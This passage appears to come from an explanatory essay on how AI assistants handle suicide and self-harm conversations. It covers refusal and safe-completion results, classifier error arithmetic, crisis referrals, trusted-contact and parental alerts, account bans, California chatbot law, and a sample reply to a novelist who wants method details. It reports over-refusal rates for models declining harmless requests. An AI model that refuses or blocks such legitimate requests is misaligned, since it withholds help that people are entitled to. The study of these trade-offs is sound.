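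Human reviewers then compared the matched models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated about 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%. The main gain was therefore in helpfulness, with no apparent loss of safety.

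The results cover illicit behavior, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but not suicide. The method seems well suited to the novelist's request, but the experiments didn't test it on a request like that. OpenAI says in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that it trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide, redirect the user toward safer responses and show local crisis resources. This is close to the third policy.

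Safe completions still give some weight to intent. Under OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing, the model should politely disengage if someone says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information. If a model applied the same rule to someone who says they want to die, it would disengage just when it had learned that the person was in danger. A more recent method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps the refusal and is designed to add explanations and constructive alternatives.

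A false alarm here means refusing a harmless request. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* reports that false alarms were very rare in tests of single messages about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075% of harmless requests, and Haiku 4.5 refused none. The three models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of requests that involved clear risk.

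Anthropic's tests also included ambiguous messages, such as questions about fiction or research, but the company doesn't give a separate score for them, though that is the score a worried novelist or sister would most want to see. In longer conversations, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. Both models date from late 2025, and Anthropic has since released newer ones.

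### Risk classifiers and crisis resources

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that meant over a million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

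ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). At the same rate, that would be at least 1.5 million people a week. The rate may have changed since OpenAI's estimate, and OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the estimate significantly. Neither a newer estimate from OpenAI nor a comparable one from Anthropic for Claude seems to have been published.

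With such a low rate, a much larger share of flags would be false alarms. If a company ran the invented classifier on 10,000 ordinary users, 15 would be at risk by OpenAI's estimate. The classifier would find 12 of these and wrongly flag about 500 others, so only one flag in 43 would be right. Real classifiers may do far better, but neither company's account of its safeguards includes the error rates needed to check.

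OpenAI has published more about how ChatGPT replies once suicide or self-harm comes up. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader scored GPT-5's October 2025 update as 91% compliant with the behavior OpenAI wanted, up from 77%. OpenAI chose these conversations because models often fail on them, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in long, difficult conversations.

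Clinicians who judged the replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. An automated score of 91% therefore shows that a model follows OpenAI's guidelines, but a given clinician might still disagree with many of its replies.

An independent test of teen accounts was much less favorable. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made. The prompts covered several mental health conditions, so this miss rate isn't specific to suicide. In a separate test, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signaled a crisis and kept to its position when they pushed back.

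A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a banner, but people who see banners too often will probably stop reading them. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to a more careful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). That seems a good way to handle an uncertain flag, because a person flagged by mistake gets at worst a slower or more cautious reply.

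### Handing a user over to a person

Companies generally leave users to contact a human helper themselves. Claude's banner draws on ThroughLine's network of helplines in more than 170 countries, and US users can call or text 988 directly from the banner. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* describes a similar approach for its assistant, Pi, which acknowledges the user's distress and directs them to local services.

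There is no measurement of how many users who see a banner offering human support go on to speak to somebody. The banner could appear at the right moments and still help very few people, especially if users chose a chatbot because they couldn't face talking to a person.

A company could automatically connect flagged users to a crisis line, but counselors would then have to handle the false alarms. With the invented figures, 490 of the 650 users connected would not be at risk. Users should therefore be able to accept or decline the handover, which also gives someone who is only writing a novel an easy way to say so.

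Involving the police is different because a frightened user can't refuse it. OpenAI said in September 2025 that, for privacy reasons, it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, according to Axios. Anthropic has internal procedures for judging how specific and imminent a suicide risk is when it learns of one through a user report or a third party, but its published protocol gives few details about what happens next.

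Users who threaten other people can be reported to the police. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026, deputies in Florida arrested a woman at home after Anthropic reported a chat in which she had allegedly threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office. According to the arrest report, Claude's safety systems flagged the chat and a human reviewed it before police were involved. Anthropic has not confirmed this case, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

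Companies can reasonably treat a threat to others differently from a wish to die. But a suicidal person who hears about the arrest may not know that the rules differ, and may tell the assistant less. If the company's rules are clear enough, an assistant could accurately explain in a sentence what it does and doesn't report.

### Trusted contacts and parental alerts

Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name one other adult whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be in serious danger. The contact has a week to accept the role. If OpenAI's software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm has come up and encouraging them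 to check in. The message doesn't include any of the chat.

Human review matters because most automated flags may be wrong. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the 160 correct flags in the invented example and dismiss 90% of the 490 false ones. They would send 144 justified alerts and 49 mistaken ones, so about three in four alerts would be right, compared with one in four without review. They would also wrongly dismiss the flags for 16 people in danger.

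Human review takes a lot of staff. If one in 1,000 of a billion weekly users needed a five-minute review, the work would occupy more than 2,000 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group examining millions of ChatGPT messages could not keep up with the disturbing content. Trusted Contact should need far fewer reviews because it covers only people who sign up. However, an alert that arrives the next morning may be too late.

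OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not reflect what the user is experiencing. A mistaken alert could embarrass the user or strain a friendship, but the user has at least agreed to that risk, chosen who hears about it and received a warning. The need for consent is also the feature's main limitation, since people with nobody to name can't use it and people who want to hide their distress may not sign up.

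Teenagers have less say over who gets an alert. When OpenAI introduced parental alerts in 2025, it said it would rather risk occasional false alarms, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025). A false alarm could be serious for a teenager whose parents react with anger, or who was asking about sexuality or abuse at home in the same chat.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT produced too few parent alerts. Testers received two across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of these prompts warranted a crisis resource. OpenAI may have missed fewer than 249 alerts, because a message can warrant a helpline number without warranting an alert to a parent, and one alert can cover several messages.

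The results from new accounts are more worrying. Testers talked about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen of them, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take several hours because it has to check the parent's identity, and that it has committed to sending alerts in under an hour once the accounts are linked. Tech Times UK reports that some of the test accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

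The testers got alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, which suggests that the system relies heavily on an account's history. That would reduce false alarms about teenagers doing homework on suicide prevention, but it would also miss a teenager who first mentions suicide on the night they are in danger. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* noted in August that OpenAI had not said how long alerts take or how often the system fails to send one.

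### Account bans

A ban makes sense for someone who repeatedly tries to get information to hurt other people, because each further attempt puts someone else at risk and the attacker loses nothing they were entitled to. A ban makes little sense as a response to questions about suicide, because it removes a source of help without making the person any safer.

Companies do close accounts for other reasons. OpenAI deactivates accounts that break its rules on violent threats and now tells parents when it does this to a linked teen account. Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be 18 or over, reviews accounts whose users say they are younger, and disables those it confirms belong to minors.

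Suppose a 16-year-old tells Claude that she is thinking about suicide and mentions her age so that it will understand her situation. If Anthropic applies its minimum-age rule mechanically, she could lose her account for what she said while asking for help. Anthropic's description of the rule doesn't mention checking for immediate danger before closing an account. Anthropic should add this check, and the closing notice should direct her to a helpline for young people.

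Neither company's account of these rules includes figures on wrongful bans or on what happens to users after a ban. A mistaken ban does more harm than any banner, and the people it hurts have trouble complaining because they have lost access to the service. A company should therefore have a person review the whole conversation before banning a user, unless it has to stop an immediate threat. It should also offer an appeal that doesn't require logging in.

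### What the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243*, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers "companion chatbots." The law defines these as AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, as well as some game characters and voice-activated speakers. The definition depends on what a system can do rather than how its maker markets it, so it probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT.

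An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details on its website. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

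From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referral notices they issued and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

The number of notices is a poor measure of safety. In the invented example, a company that showed a notice to every flagged user would report 650, but readers would not learn that 490 of these were false alarms or that 40 people in danger got nothing. A company that followed the third policy would report 10,000, which could look alarming or impressive, but readers still could not tell whether anyone got help. Independent tests with known answers would be more useful, as would the share of users who contacted a service after a referral.

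The law also doesn't settle how to respond to the novelist's request. It requires a referral when a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts, but someone who hides them behind a story may not have expressed them in a way a company would recognize. The law doesn't require the company to close the chat, and the company may still offer support to everyone who asks.

California added to these rules on September 10, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 laws meant to protect children from technology (LAist, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*, 2026). They include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026) and penalties for technology companies that harm children (Education Week, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026). Maria Raine, Adam Raine's mother,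 attended an event for the laws that day.

Session limits could reduce dependence and the risk that safeguards weaken in a long conversation. However, a child might be talking about suicide when the time runs out. A company that applies such a limit should make sure the child has reached somebody before the session ends, or at least switch to a response that keeps offering crisis help.

Companies still have a lot of freedom in handling these cases. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that works with AI companies, says that chatbots detect, evaluate and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways. It wants industry-wide guidance, starting with suicide and self-harm. Common tests and published error rates would be a good start, because users currently can't tell which assistant is more likely to notice that they are in danger.

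### A sample reply

Suppose a man asks an assistant for the details of a suicide method for his novel. The assistant declines, and he calls it a worthless piece of junk and demands the details again. Nothing else in the chat suggests that he is at risk. The assistant could reply with these six lines.

| Line of the reply | Why it is there |
| --- | --- |
| "Please drop the insults. I'd still like to help with this chapter." | This is redirection. He doesn't have to apologize before he can continue. |
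| "I won't give details of how someone could kill themselves, and that's the same for everyone." | It refuses the content without calling him a liar. It also makes clear that a different story won't change the answer, and doesn't explain how the safeguard works. |
| "We could tell the scene from his sister's side, starting when he stops answering her messages. I can draft that now." | If he is a novelist, he gets something he can use tonight. The scene doesn't need a method. |
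| "I ask everyone who brings this up: are you having thoughts of suicide yourself?" | It gives the people a classifier misses a chance to say so. Saying "everyone" makes the question less of an accusation, but the company has to make sure it is true. |
| "If you are, tell me and we'll leave the book for later. In the US, you can also call or text 988 at any hour." | He knows what will happen if he says yes, and has a way to reach a person. Elsewhere, the assistant would name a local line. |
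| "If you aren't, tell me what his sister knows at this point and I'll start writing." | It accepts that the answer may be no and gives him an easy way to carry on. |

If he says no, the assistant should write the scene and not raise the question again unless something new comes up. It should still withhold the method, because his answer may not be true. If he ignores the question and describes the sister, the assistant can still write the scene, but it shouldn't treat his silence as a no.

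If he says yes, the novel no longer matters. The assistant should ask whether he is safe right now and who could be with him tonight, then help him contact that person or a crisis line. He may start insulting it again while they do this, and it can ignore most of the insults.

Six lines may be too many for someone who is drunk or panicking. If the man had already written that he was saying goodbye to people, the assistant should leave out the insults and the chapter, tell him it won't help with a method, and ask whether he is thinking about killing himself.
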